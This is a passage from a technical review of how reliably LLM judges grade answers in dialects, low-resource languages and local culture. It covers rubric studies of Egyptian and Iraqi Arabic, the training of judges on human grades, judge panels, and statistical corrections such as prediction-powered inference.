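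The low tau in *Samiksha* is less surprising given how close the models were. The 14 models' average human scores had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, so even a small bias for or against particular models could change the order. *Samiksha* had left out models that repeated the prompt or wrote in the wrong script, whereas *PARIKSHA* had included models that could barely write some of the languages.

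When people graded the answers, the models differed most on local knowledge, with 0.30 points between the best and the worst. The judges gave local knowledge their highest average score, 2.72 out of 3, and the top score was 2.99, which left almost no room to tell good models apart. The judges also lacked information that the people had. They saw only the question and the answer, so they couldn't reliably tell which country the user lived in. For example, when asked in Bengali about paying electricity bills, one model named payment services from Bangladesh, but the question came from India, where many people also speak Bengali.

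### Into Tigrinya and back

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, report what seems to be a much better result for languages with little text. In their translation test, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mark from 1 to 5 how much of the original meaning survived. Three professional linguists marked 300 of these round trips, spread over 12 languages. This is how the judges' average mark compared with the linguists':

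| Languages | Correlation | Judges minus people |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource (such as German) | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Middle (such as Czech) | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| Low-resource (such as Tigrinya) | 0.78 | 0.00 |

Agreement was no weaker for low-resource languages, because the judges only compared English text with English text and never read those languages. The linguists, who were native English speakers, did the same. Burkert and colleagues chose this design because earlier work had found judges unreliable when they grade low-resource languages directly.

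The result doesn't extend to dialect or local culture. A clumsy Tigrinya sentence can still translate back into good English, and nobody checks whether a Tigrinya speaker would accept the Tigrinya. The idioms and cultural allusions in the sentences are English, and the judge receives a note explaining them. The benchmark also leaves out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, and its Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic.

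Models do badly when *M-GATE* asks them to judge other languages directly. In a separate task, they had to say whether a single sentence contained a grammatical error. Half of the sentences did, and the two leading models were right about 68% of the time. Linguists had picked sentences that fooled other models, so this result exaggerates how often a judge would fail on ordinary text. Still, the models more often accepted faulty sentences than rejected correct ones, which would make them lenient judges of language.

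The translation test illustrates the error model well. Burkert and colleagues note that the judges' severity, 0.21 points on average, doesn't change the ranking of models because the same judges grade every model. That is right if the judges are equally severe on every model, but the linguists marked too few round trips to check this for each model. The severity does vary by language. The judges were about 0.3 points harsher on the first two groups, which makes the low-resource languages look slightly better in a comparison between languages. The actual gaps between languages are much larger, about 2.4 points between German and Fijian.

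The researchers also measured self-preference by comparing each judge's mark with the average of the other two on the same text. Judges favoured models from their own company by only 0.025 points on the five-point scale. This method can't detect a bias that all three judges share, which is the kind *Samiksha* may have found with GPT-5.

### Four systems translating into Egyptian Arabic

One recent study does rank models on dialect. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested translation from English into the Arabic of 15 countries and into Modern Standard Arabic. For Egyptian, they also had people mark 100 sentences from each of four systems, from 0 to 100, separately for accuracy and dialect:

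| System | Accuracy | Dialect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Command-R | 93.4 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 | 64.7 |

EuroLLM is a real counterpart to Model S in the earlier example. It translated the meaning almost as well as the other systems but mostly wrote standard Arabic. The four systems' accuracy scores differ by only 3.3 points, so a judge that ignored dialect would have had little basis for ranking EuroLLM far behind.

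GPT-5-nano judged the translations and was told to take off 50 points if the dialect was completely wrong. Its average scores for the systems correlated well with people's. Scores from COMET, an older program that predicts how people would rate a translation, did not. COMET tended to give standard Arabic higher scores even when it had a dialect translation for comparison, so it penalised the systems that had translated into dialect as instructed.

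This is encouraging for judges that have to look for dialect, but a correlation over four systems is very weak evidence. EuroLLM scores so far below the other three that it nearly determines the result by itself. A judge that gave EuroLLM the same average as people did but reversed the order of the other three, by swapping the averages of Jais and Command-R, would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the human marks. Jon and colleagues say that their human sample is too small to confirm the finding.

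### What a developer can use the ranking for

A judge's ranking is most useful for dropping clearly weak models before native speakers grade the rest. In the Bengali, Gujarati and Hindi leaderboards of *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 put the same models in the leading group as people did (five, four and six models), even where it got their order wrong. Such screening works only if the models differ widely. In *Samiksha*, people's marks placed all four Qwen models in the top five, but the judges ranked them second, seventh, eighth and tenth, so a developer who kept the judges' top five would have dropped three of them.

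None of these results supports using a judge alone to pick the best of several strong models for Bengali speakers, or to claim that one competent model is slightly better than another. Grading more answers would narrow the error bars but wouldn't reduce the judge's bias for or against particular models. To estimate that bias, people have to grade some answers from every model being compared, because the judge's error on one model's answers can't be used to estimate its error on another's.

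Comparing two versions of the same model should be safer when the change between them leaves the language alone, as better arithmetic would. The two versions tend to write alike, so much of the judge's bias should cancel, although none of these studies tested this. This reasoning fails when the change affects the dialect itself. When Elozeiri and colleagues steered Fanar towards Moroccan Arabic, the judge's average score rose while the human raters' average fell.

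Models should be ranked on dialect using a separate dialect score. Even then, the evidence supports a judge's ranking only when the difference is large, such as between a system that writes Egyptian Arabic and one that writes standard Arabic. None of these studies shows that a judge would correctly rank models as close as Jais and GPT-4.1-mini, which differ by 2.5 points in dialect.

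## Do rubrics, reference answers, training or panels fix the grading?

Developers can try to make a judge more accurate by giving it a rubric, a correct answer or examples of errors, by training it on human grades, or by combining its verdicts with those of other judges. The most detailed test of rubrics for dialect and local culture is the Egyptian and Iraqi study by Abdoli and colleagues at Perle AI, a company with its own network of experts.

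### Rubrics for Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic

Native speakers wrote 103 prompts, 70 in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi, about half on culture and half on language. They tried each prompt on a model first, and revised or dropped it if the model answered perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Muse Spark, a model from Meta, then wrote 302 answers. One native speaker graded each answer, and the judges applied the same rubrics. The table gives their errors in percentage points:

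| Judge | Mean absolute deviation | Signed error | Deviation on culture | Deviation on language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | −1.1 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 | +3.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.4 | +6.1 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 12.4 | +6.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0 | +2.0 | 15.4 | 10.6 |

Four of the five judges were lenient and all five did worse on culture than on language, but their scores followed the experts' fairly closely. The experts' average scores ranged from −23% for Muse Spark on Iraqi culture to 95% for Gemini on Egyptian language. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have been off by at least 34 points on average.

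One prompt asks what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The nicknames come from the notes' colours, red and green. The rubric gives 10 points for each name, 8 for explaining that they come from the colours, 5 for keeping to the two notes in question and 4 for natural Iraqi dialect, a total of 37. Muse Spark's answer earned none of these points. The expert also listed six errors in it, with penalties of 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 points, so the score was

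100 × (0 − 26) / 37 = −70.3%.

The two 5-point errors were both about money slang. The answer gave a word that means 100 US dollars as a name for 100,000 dinars, and a phrase that means 1,000 dollars as a name for 10,000 dinars. A judge that missed both would arrive at

100 × (0 − 16) / 37 = −43.2%.

That is 27 points too high, more than twice the average deviation of any judge in the study.

Avoiding this mistake requires no knowledge of Iraqi slang, because the criteria explain what the words mean. Abdoli and colleagues told the experts to put every necessary fact into the criterion itself, as in "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa". Only one of the eleven criteria for the banknote answer, worth 4 points for natural Iraqi dialect, requires knowledge that the rubric doesn't supply.

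### Errors that an expert has already found

The negative criteria make the test easier than it looks. They listed only errors that the expert had already found in the answer, so a program that marked every error "present" without reading the answer would have agreed with the expert on all of them.

This design may also explain some of the four judges' leniency, because the only mistake a judge can make on the negative criteria is to overlook an error, which raises the score. GPT-5.4's scores were slightly too low on average, so it must have withheld more points on the positive criteria than it wrongly awarded.

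A developer can reuse the positive criteria for any new model, but each negative one applies to only one answer. By the time the judge receives the negative criteria, a native speaker has already read and graded that answer, so the judge saves no work. With the positive criteria alone, the banknote answer would score 0% instead of −70.3%, and an answer that gave both nicknames correctly and then invented a history for them could get full marks.

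Penalties can also lower the scores of long answers. Muse Spark was the best of the three models at finding the right dialect term, but it then added alternative terms and made-up origins, either of which could lose it points. Without such penalties, a judge may score a long answer higher. In 24% of the cases where GPT-5 disagreed strongly with Vo and Koyejo's annotators, it had mistaken length for logical consistency, even though it had a rubric.

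The human scores have a weakness too, because the Iraqi experts seem to have been stricter than the Egyptian ones. Per answer, they recorded terms or customs attributed to the wrong place about 117 times as often, but recorded invented facts only 1.7 times as often. Abdoli and colleagues suspect that strictness explains much of the first difference, because a lenient grader is more likely to let a slightly misplaced term pass than an invented fact. A judge that follows these rubrics faithfully will reproduce each group's strictness, so its scores can't show whether the models are more accurate about Egypt than about Iraq.

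The researchers attribute the judges' trouble with culture to criteria that depend on a native speaker's unstated knowledge. They labelled every criterion as explicit or implicit but don't report how often the judges were right on each kind. Alternatively, the cultural rubrics may have carried heavier penalties, so that one wrong verdict moved the score further. The stricter Iraqi grading is an unlikely cause, since Iraqi prompts make up a smaller share of the culture prompts (15 of 53) than of the language prompts (18 of 50).

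*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers some support for the researchers' explanation. Three people and five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) graded the same answers to cultural questions under several rubrics. On answer quality, the judges' agreement with people was 0.42, or 88% of the agreement among people. On two more subjective rubrics, the judges' agreement with people was 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the human level. The answers and graders were the same, so the difference must come from the rubrics.

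Rewording a vague rubric may not help if nobody checks the result against human grades. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people. A developer who measured only the agreement between judges would have thought the grading had improved.

### Reference answers

Much of a rubric's value may lie in the correct answer it contains. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges on exam answers and found that, with a rubric, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer.

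When the correct answer is short and fixed, judges now make few mistakes. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked only whether a response contained the reference answer, allowing for other names and spellings. It matched human labels 98.0% of the time overall and at least 95.5% in every language. But the human labelers were also checking only for the reference answer, so these figures don't cover correct answers that the reference leaves out. In the riddle study by Nguyen and colleagues, judges rejected at least a quarter of such answers.

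For longer answers, *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) directly measured whether an English reference helps a judge grade an answer in another language. The study used English references because they are much easier to find. Translators put 500 prompts into Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. GPT-4o wrote answers meant to deserve a particular mark from 1 to 5, and people checked the answers and their translations.

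The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to grade answers in these languages, once with English references and once without. Its weighted kappa with the intended marks ranged across languages from 0.69 to 0.75 with references and from 0.63 to 0.68 without them. They tried a translated reference only in French, where it worked about as well as the English one (0.73 against 0.75).

This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o the meanings of obscure idioms. One likely reason is that Doddapaneni and colleagues used general prompts, such as planning and reasoning tasks, which a judge can often grade without a reference. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller effect in translation. A reference raised the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a judge and people from 0.36 to 0.39 for cultural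 adaptation, and from 0.45 to 0.47 for naturalness. The paper calls references crucial, which seems too strong for gains of this size.

Judges also sometimes ignore the reference answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues read the cases where their trained judge was wrong by two points or more. On reasoning and mathematics questions, it had often solved the problem itself instead of using the reference in its prompt. Its solutions tended to be right in German and French but were frequently wrong in languages with less text, where the reference would have been most useful.

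English references also have limits that these experiments couldn't show, because they included no dialects. A judge can use an English reference to check what Iraqis call a banknote, but not whether the rest of the sentence sounds Iraqi. Even a reference in dialect contains only one of many natural wordings, and a judge that treats it as the standard may mark down the others.

### Telling the judge what to look for

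An easier approach is to describe the errors in the prompt. *JuICE* first asked Gemma-4-31B to find cultural and linguistic mistakes, then added definitions of thin and thick errors and example paragraphs with the errors marked. Recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.441, less than it typically varied between runs with different prompts.

With the shorter prompt, the judge found about 34 of every 100 listed errors and made about 57 marks in all. With the longer prompt, it found between 38 and 39 and made about 74 marks. Only about a quarter of the additional marks matched a listed error, though some of the others may have flagged real errors missing from the list.

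With definitions and examples of every type of error, recall rose by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. But with examples of thin errors only, recall fell in four of the five thick categories, perhaps because the examples implied that the judge should report only thin errors. Recall rose by 8 points for English answers about Bangladesh but hardly at all for American answers, although most of the errors people found in the American answers were thick.

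Two stronger judges gained more on thick cultural errors, which matter most here. Averaged over the prompts with definitions, examples or both, recall for these errors rose by 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash. Precision fell by about 4 points for each, and F1 fell slightly. The researchers ran each prompt only once on these two models. Longer instructions are a poor choice if the number of marks goes straight into a score, but they could still be worthwhile if a local reader checks the judge's marks afterwards, because the reader can discard a false alarm but won't see an error that the judge missed.

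*JuICE* notes that a prompt can only draw out knowledge already in the model. For example, a definition of connotation won't teach a judge model what jasmine means at a Javanese funeral if it hasn't already learned this.

### Training a judge on human grades

Training could supply the missing knowledge. Li and de Wynter trained Qwen3 8B on about 800 human-graded answers in each variety and tested it on about 200 others. The results look encouraging for every variety except Geordie:

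| Variety | AC1 before | AC1 after | Bad answers caught before | Bad answers caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.85 | 0.91 | 3% | at most 1.5% |
| Yorkshire | 0.81 | 0.96 | 2–2.5% | at most 1% |
| Geordie | 0.41 | 0.42 | 9% | 4% |
| West Frisian | 0.45 | 0.54 | about 30% | about 42% |
| Cornish English | 0.15 | 0.40 | 16% | 39% |

The last two columns are not in the paper. They give the share of all test answers that native speakers had rejected and that the judge also failed. This share follows from the published accuracy A and F1:

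bad answers caught = A − F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

In African American English, Yorkshire English and Geordie, the trained judge caught fewer bad answers than the untrained one. Its agreement with people rose or held steady because it failed fewer good answers. In the first two varieties, its accuracy, F1 and AC1 equal those of a judge that passes every answer. In Geordie, AC1 barely changed even though the judge caught half as many bad answers. A developer who trains a judge to find bad dialect should therefore check separately how it grades the answers that people rejected.

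The judge did improve on Cornish, catching more than twice as many bad answers. But it also rejected more good ones, and the share of answers it correctly passed fell from 39% to 31%. Much of the gain may also have little to do with dialect. Accuracy rose by 35 points on programming tasks, which made up a quarter of the prompts. If the test had the same mix, these tasks account for more than half of the overall 15-point gain. Native speakers had approved only about a quarter of the Cornish programming answers, so a judge could improve a lot just by learning to fail them.

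The researchers also trained a separate judge for each criterion, and the results support the same conclusion. For Cornish, AC1 rose by 0.13 on whether an answer was in the right variety and by 0.04 on whether it was grammatical, well below the 0.25 rise for the overall label.

Other kinds of training worked less well. In preference training, a model learns to favour the better of two outputs. Li and de Wynter tried it only for Cornish, where the trained judge had an AC1 of 0.13. The 17-point fall in accuracy they report is relative to the judge trained directly on human labels. Compared with the untrained judge, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so preference training did not help here and may have done slight harm.

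The researchers also had the best available model for a variety write and label 1,000 extra examples. Training on these raised AC1 from 0.83 to 0.93 for Yorkshire and from 0.47 to 0.56 for West Frisian, but lowered it from 0.16 to 0.06 for Cornish. The artificial examples failed for Cornish, where improvement was most needed, because the model that labelled them was a poor judge of Cornish. They did not work better than human grades for any variety.

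Doddapaneni and colleagues had far more training data, 100,000 automatically translated examples per language. Their small trained judge reached an average kappa of 0.73 with the intended marks, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o, which had no special training. The training and test answers came from similar methods, however, and the advantage was less consistent on answers that models had written in the ordinary way. There, three native speakers per language marked 100 answers, and the correlations with their average marks were:

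| Judge | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The trained judge did better in three languages and worse in Hindi. With 100 answers per language, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

What the model learned from this training is also less clear than it seems. A judge trained only on English answers had a kappa of 0.08 when it graded Hindi. A judge trained on German answers reached 0.70 in Hindi, close to the 0.74 of one trained on Hindi. The German-trained judge probably learned how to compare a foreign-language answer with English instructions, since German answers can't have taught it much Hindi. That skill would help little in deciding whether Geordie sounds natural.

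Llama's tokenizer also splits Telugu into so many tokens that about 20% of the Telugu examples exceeded the judge's length limit. Any dialect whose spelling produces many tokens could cause the same problem.

### Asking the same judge in several languages

A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer in different languages, and Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tried to turn this weakness into a repair. Their method has four steps:

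1. The judge translates the question and answer into several languages, usually four.
2. It grades each version separately and gives its reasons.
3. If the verdicts conflict, it receives all of them, with the reasons, and grades again.
4. It stops when the verdicts agree or after three rounds.

Agreement is the share of verdict pairs that match, and the judge stops early only if this share reaches 0.8. Four versions give six pairs, and if one verdict differs, only three pairs match, a share of 0.5. In practice, the judge stops early only when all four verdicts are the same.

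The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions, pairing each with either a right or a wrong option for the judge to pass or fail. Accuracy improved modestly, as three of the datasets show:

| Judge and method | Cause and effect | Pronouns | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one verdict | 58.6% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vote across languages | 49.0% | 50.4% | 75.3% |
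| Qwen2.5-7B, second look in one language | 60.7% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 63.4% | 72.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1, one verdict | 82.8% | – | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1, full method | 85.4% | – | 96.9% |

With a simple vote across languages, Qwen did no better than guessing on two of these datasets. Reconsidering in one language also helped, so part of the full method's gain came from taking a second look. The rest seems to come from the conflicting reasons.

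Fu and Lu also argue that verdicts in different languages contain complementary information, because at least one of them is usually right. That argument is weak when there are only two possible verdicts, because one of them must be right whenever the languages disagree. Eight coin tosses would include the right verdict 99.6% of the time. The accuracy figures in the table are better evidence for the method.

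More agreement did not always mean better grading. When Fu and Lu allowed up to five rounds, agreement between languages kept rising, but the judge's accuracy peaked at the third round and then fell slightly.

The study's questions were in standard languages, so it didn't test the method on dialect. Translating a Yorkshire answer into Turkish removes the dialect, so the translated versions could help a judge check the facts but not how the dialect sounds. And if the judge misreads a local reference, such as an Iraqi nickname, when it translates the answer, all four versions will contain the same mistake.

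### Panels of judges

A panel of different judges works best when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each 70% accurate and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

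Real judges share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong much more often than the simple calculation suggests.

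In the Egyptian and Iraqi study, the five judges' signed errors average +3.4 points, so a panel of all five would probably have been more lenient than GPT-5.4 alone. The panel's scores might still have been closer to the experts' on individual answers than GPT-5.4's, because averaging would have reduced scattered errors such as Grok's. Abdoli and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Voting also makes it harder to find errors that most judges miss, such as the missing cultural context in *JuICE*. If three judges each independently found 30% of these errors, a majority vote would find only 21.6%. Counting every error that any judge reports would raise this to 65.7%, but it would also include every judge's false alarms.

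Only one of these studies directly tested voting on dialect, and its results are discouraging, though hard to interpret. Li and de Wynter combined their judges' verdicts on each of the six criteria and found that a majority vote generally lowered performance. Requiring all the judges to agree worked better than a majority vote, but outside Cornish it was still worse than the average single judge. In African American English, requiring agreement lowered F1 by 21 points, and a strict majority vote lowered it by 81. The 81-point drop is hard to reconcile with judges that were mostly right individually, and the paper doesn't explain it. Voting raised F1 in Cornish English from 42.3 to 59.4, but in the main experiment a judge could have scored about 63 by passing every answer.

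## What should people still grade, and how many answers?

A developer who uses an LLM judge on dialect or local culture needs some human grades to check it, but researchers often skip that check in the languages where judges are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, as of November 2025 and found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned LLM judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned a multilingual or low-resource setting, and 33 of those used a model to grade text.

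Of the 33, 23 compared the judge with human grades or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge agreed with itself, and eight ran no direct check. Fifteen relied on a single family of models, ten of them on GPT. The search terms did not include "dialect" or "variety", so practice in dialect research could be better or worse.

Even the figure of 23 is too high, because some of the checks were done only in English. One project built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared its judgments with people's only in English. Among the papers with no check, one translated the MT-Bench questions into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's record in English. Another used GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score answers in Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, without checking the scores.

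A judge that grades well in English can follow the instructions and apply the rubric, but it may still misread Yorùbá or miss what a Yorùbá speaker would find odd. The judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested did worst in Swahili and Yorùbá. The best prompt in English may also not be the best in another language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers must validate both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language.

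The survey recommends that researchers validate the judge in every language they use it for, and have people grade at least a subset of the answers. They should check whether an older measure would work just as well, and use one, such as chrF, alongside the judge to catch answers in the wrong variety. They should also test cultural knowledge separately from language skill. Under the accompanying checklist, authors should state which languages they did not validate the judge in, and give a margin of error for each language.

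How people check a judge's labels also matters. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), five people reviewed a judge's labels in seven languages, including Igbo and Yoruba, and confirmed 104 of 117 (89%). The sample averages only about 17 labels per language. If people confirm 15 of 17, the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 97%. The reviewers also saw the judge's answer before giving their own. In *JuICE*, people confirmed models' marks more often than each other's, so graders should record their own verdict before they see the judge's.

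### The case for less human grading

If three people each spend three minutes on every answer, grading 5,000 answers takes 750 person-hours, and grading 5,000 in each of twelve dialects takes 9,000. A developer who wants to know by the afternoon whether a change improved a model can't wait that long. Zheng and colleagues gave scale and fast iteration as main reasons for using language models as judges.

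Graders can also be hard to find. Only two people graded the AmaXhosa stories, and one person represented all Gulf speakers in the Arabic sarcasm study. Requiring three native speakers to grade each answer could mean that nobody tests a small dialect.

Human graders are biased and inconsistent, but that is a better argument for clearer instructions and more graders than for leaving people out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that people, for example, give too much weight to apparent authority and overlook misinformation. LLM judges also favour answers with citations, even invented ones, and the same paper notes that judges trained on human grades inherit human biases. For some questions, human judgement is the only standard. Whether a sentence sounds natural to Geordie speakers, for instance, depends on what they think of it.

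The arguments from cost and speed are stronger, but they only show that people can't grade everything. A random sample may be enough.

### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for sciences such as astronomy and ecology. Applied to grading, it has four steps:

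1. The judge grades a large number of answers, N.
2. People grade a smaller number, n, drawn at random from the same collection, and the judge grades these as well.
3. On the n answers, the developer subtracts each human grade from the judge's grade and averages the differences. This is the judge's average error.
4. The developer subtracts that error from the judge's average on the N answers.

With f for the judge's grade and y for the human grade,

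corrected average = (1/N) Σfᵢ − (1/n) Σ(fⱼ − yⱼ)

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(f − y)/n.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The developer can make the first term of the variance as small as they like by having the judge grade more answers, but only more human grades can shrink the second. An estimate from human grades alone would have a variance of Var(y)/n, so the method saves work when the judge's errors vary less than the human grades do.

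Suppose people grade 200 answers and pass 136 of them, or 68%, and a judge grades another 5,000. Here are the results with two imaginary judges:

| | People alone | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers passed, of 200 | – | 36 | 10 |
| Good answers failed, of 200 | – | 10 | 2 |
| Disagreement with people | – | 23% | 6% |
| Judge's pass rate on the 5,000 | – | 82% | 73% |
| Average error, in points | – | +13 | +4 |
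| Corrected pass rate | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Margin of error, in points | ±6.5 | ±6.5 | ±3.6 |
| Equivalent number of human grades | 200 | 199 | 657 |

The correction removes the bias of both judges, but only the strong judge reduces the amount of human grading needed. The weak judge's 5,000 grades add nothing to the 200 human ones, even though it agrees with people 77% of the time. Without the correction, a developer would report the weak judge's pass rate of 82% with a margin of error of about one point, but the actual error would be much larger.

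A very poor judge can make the corrected average less precise than the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on the N answers − judge's average on the n answers).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight, the number of human grades that the combination is worth is

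n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. The weak judge's ρ² is 0.19, which makes the 200 human grades worth about 240. The strong judge's is 0.74, which makes them worth about 700.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive rules of thumb for ρ². A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes the human grades about 1.5 times as valuable. It is not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2, and the weak judge's ρ² is just under 0.2.

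High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. After training, Li and de Wynter's Yorkshire judge agreed with native speakers on about 96% of answers, but its scores matched those of a judge that passes everything. The grades of such a judge never vary, so adding them to 200 human grades wouldn't make an estimate any more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that no level of agreement below 100% guarantees a reduction in the number of human grades needed.

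Dorner and colleagues also prove an upper limit for pass/fail grading. If the judge agrees with people on no more answers than the tested model gets right, an unbiased correction can at most double the value of the human grades. The average judge met that condition in Li and de Wynter's tests of Yorkshire and African American English, where people approved a larger share of the answers than the judge graded correctly. In experiments on English questions, Dorner and colleagues seldom found more than a twofold gain, except when strong models graded much weaker ones. The judges were from 2024 or earlier, and a better judge could exceed the limit if it agreed with people on more answers than the tested model got right.

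An older correction uses how often the judge passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. The correction divides by the sum of the two rates minus one, which for the weak judge is 0.93 + 0.44 − 1, or about 0.36, so any sampling error nearly triples. The weak judge's margin would be about ±14 points instead of ±6.5.

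### Good agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction

Researchers often report that a model judge agrees closely with people, then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found that, for marks on a scale, this practice was most likely to produce false findings when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because random errors hide a poor judge's bias, whereas a steadier judge makes fewer of them, so even a small bias can look like a real difference.

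In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses artificial data, a developer rewrites a system's instructions to make its feedback plainer and shorter. The judge favours long answers, so its scores show no improvement (−0.08 points out of 25), although its agreement with the human grades is 0.83. After a correction based on 15 hand-graded items per version, the plainer version scores 1.43 points higher than the original, close to the true gain of 1.5. A judge that marked down dialect could hide an improvement in a model's dialect in the same way.

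The correction applies only to the exact judge and prompt that produced it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed the worked examples in a judge's prompt but kept the graded answers the same. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos and 15.6 on another. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. A developer who adds five approved Geordie answers to the prompt should therefore measure the judge's error again.

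Developers have begun to use the method with LLM judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to evaluate systems that rank documents, and tests it on a public benchmark and a live product. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several judges with different costs, and works out how to divide a budget between those judges and human graders. Neither paper tests the method on dialect.

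### How many answers, and from which dialects

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each condition in a comparison, and gives no results below 15. That is enough for the formulas to work, but not for a precise result. With 30 human grades and no judge, the margin in the example above would be about ±17 points. To reach a chosen margin, people would have to grade this many answers:

| Margin of error, in points | People alone | Weak judge | Strong judge |
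|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 84 | 83 | 23 |
| ±5 | 335 | 344 | 96 |
| ±3 | 929 | 1,041 | 300 |

These figures use the simpler formula. With the best weight, the weak judge would need about 275 human grades for a margin of ±5 points.

Each dialect needs its own sample because a judge's error in one is a poor predictor of its error in another. In the African diabetes stories, the judges scored Kikuyu stories too low and Xichangana stories far too high. Suppose a judge scores Kikuyu 10 points too low and Xichangana 40 points too high. A sample drawn equally from both would show an average error of 15 points too high. Subtracting 15 from every score would correct the combined average, but it would leave Xichangana 25 points too high and Kikuyu 25 points too low, which is worse for Kikuyu than no correction.

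The work a judge saves differs just as much. GPT-5.5's correlation with the graders was 0.88 for Luo and 0.28 for AmaXhosa. If those figures held in a larger test, and the judge graded an unlimited number of stories, 100 human grades would be worth about 440 for Luo but only 109 for AmaXhosa.

The same reasoning applies to the models under test, since a judge can favour one model over another. Five models in four dialects make 20 combinations, so a margin of ±5 points for each would take 1,920 human grades with the strong judge and 6,700 without it. All five models should answer the same questions, and people should grade each model's answers to the same ones, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out.

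Many dialect tests are too small to need a model judge. The Egyptian and Iraqi study had 302 answers, and native speakers graded all of them. A judge becomes useful when there are thousands of answers, or when a developer wants to rerun the test every week.

### Answers on which judges disagree

A common way to save effort is to have several judges grade every answer and send people only the answers on which the judges disagree. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests that a developer using a single judge should count a tie or ask a person if the judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places. Both are sensible ways to find hard answers, but they miss the errors that judges share.

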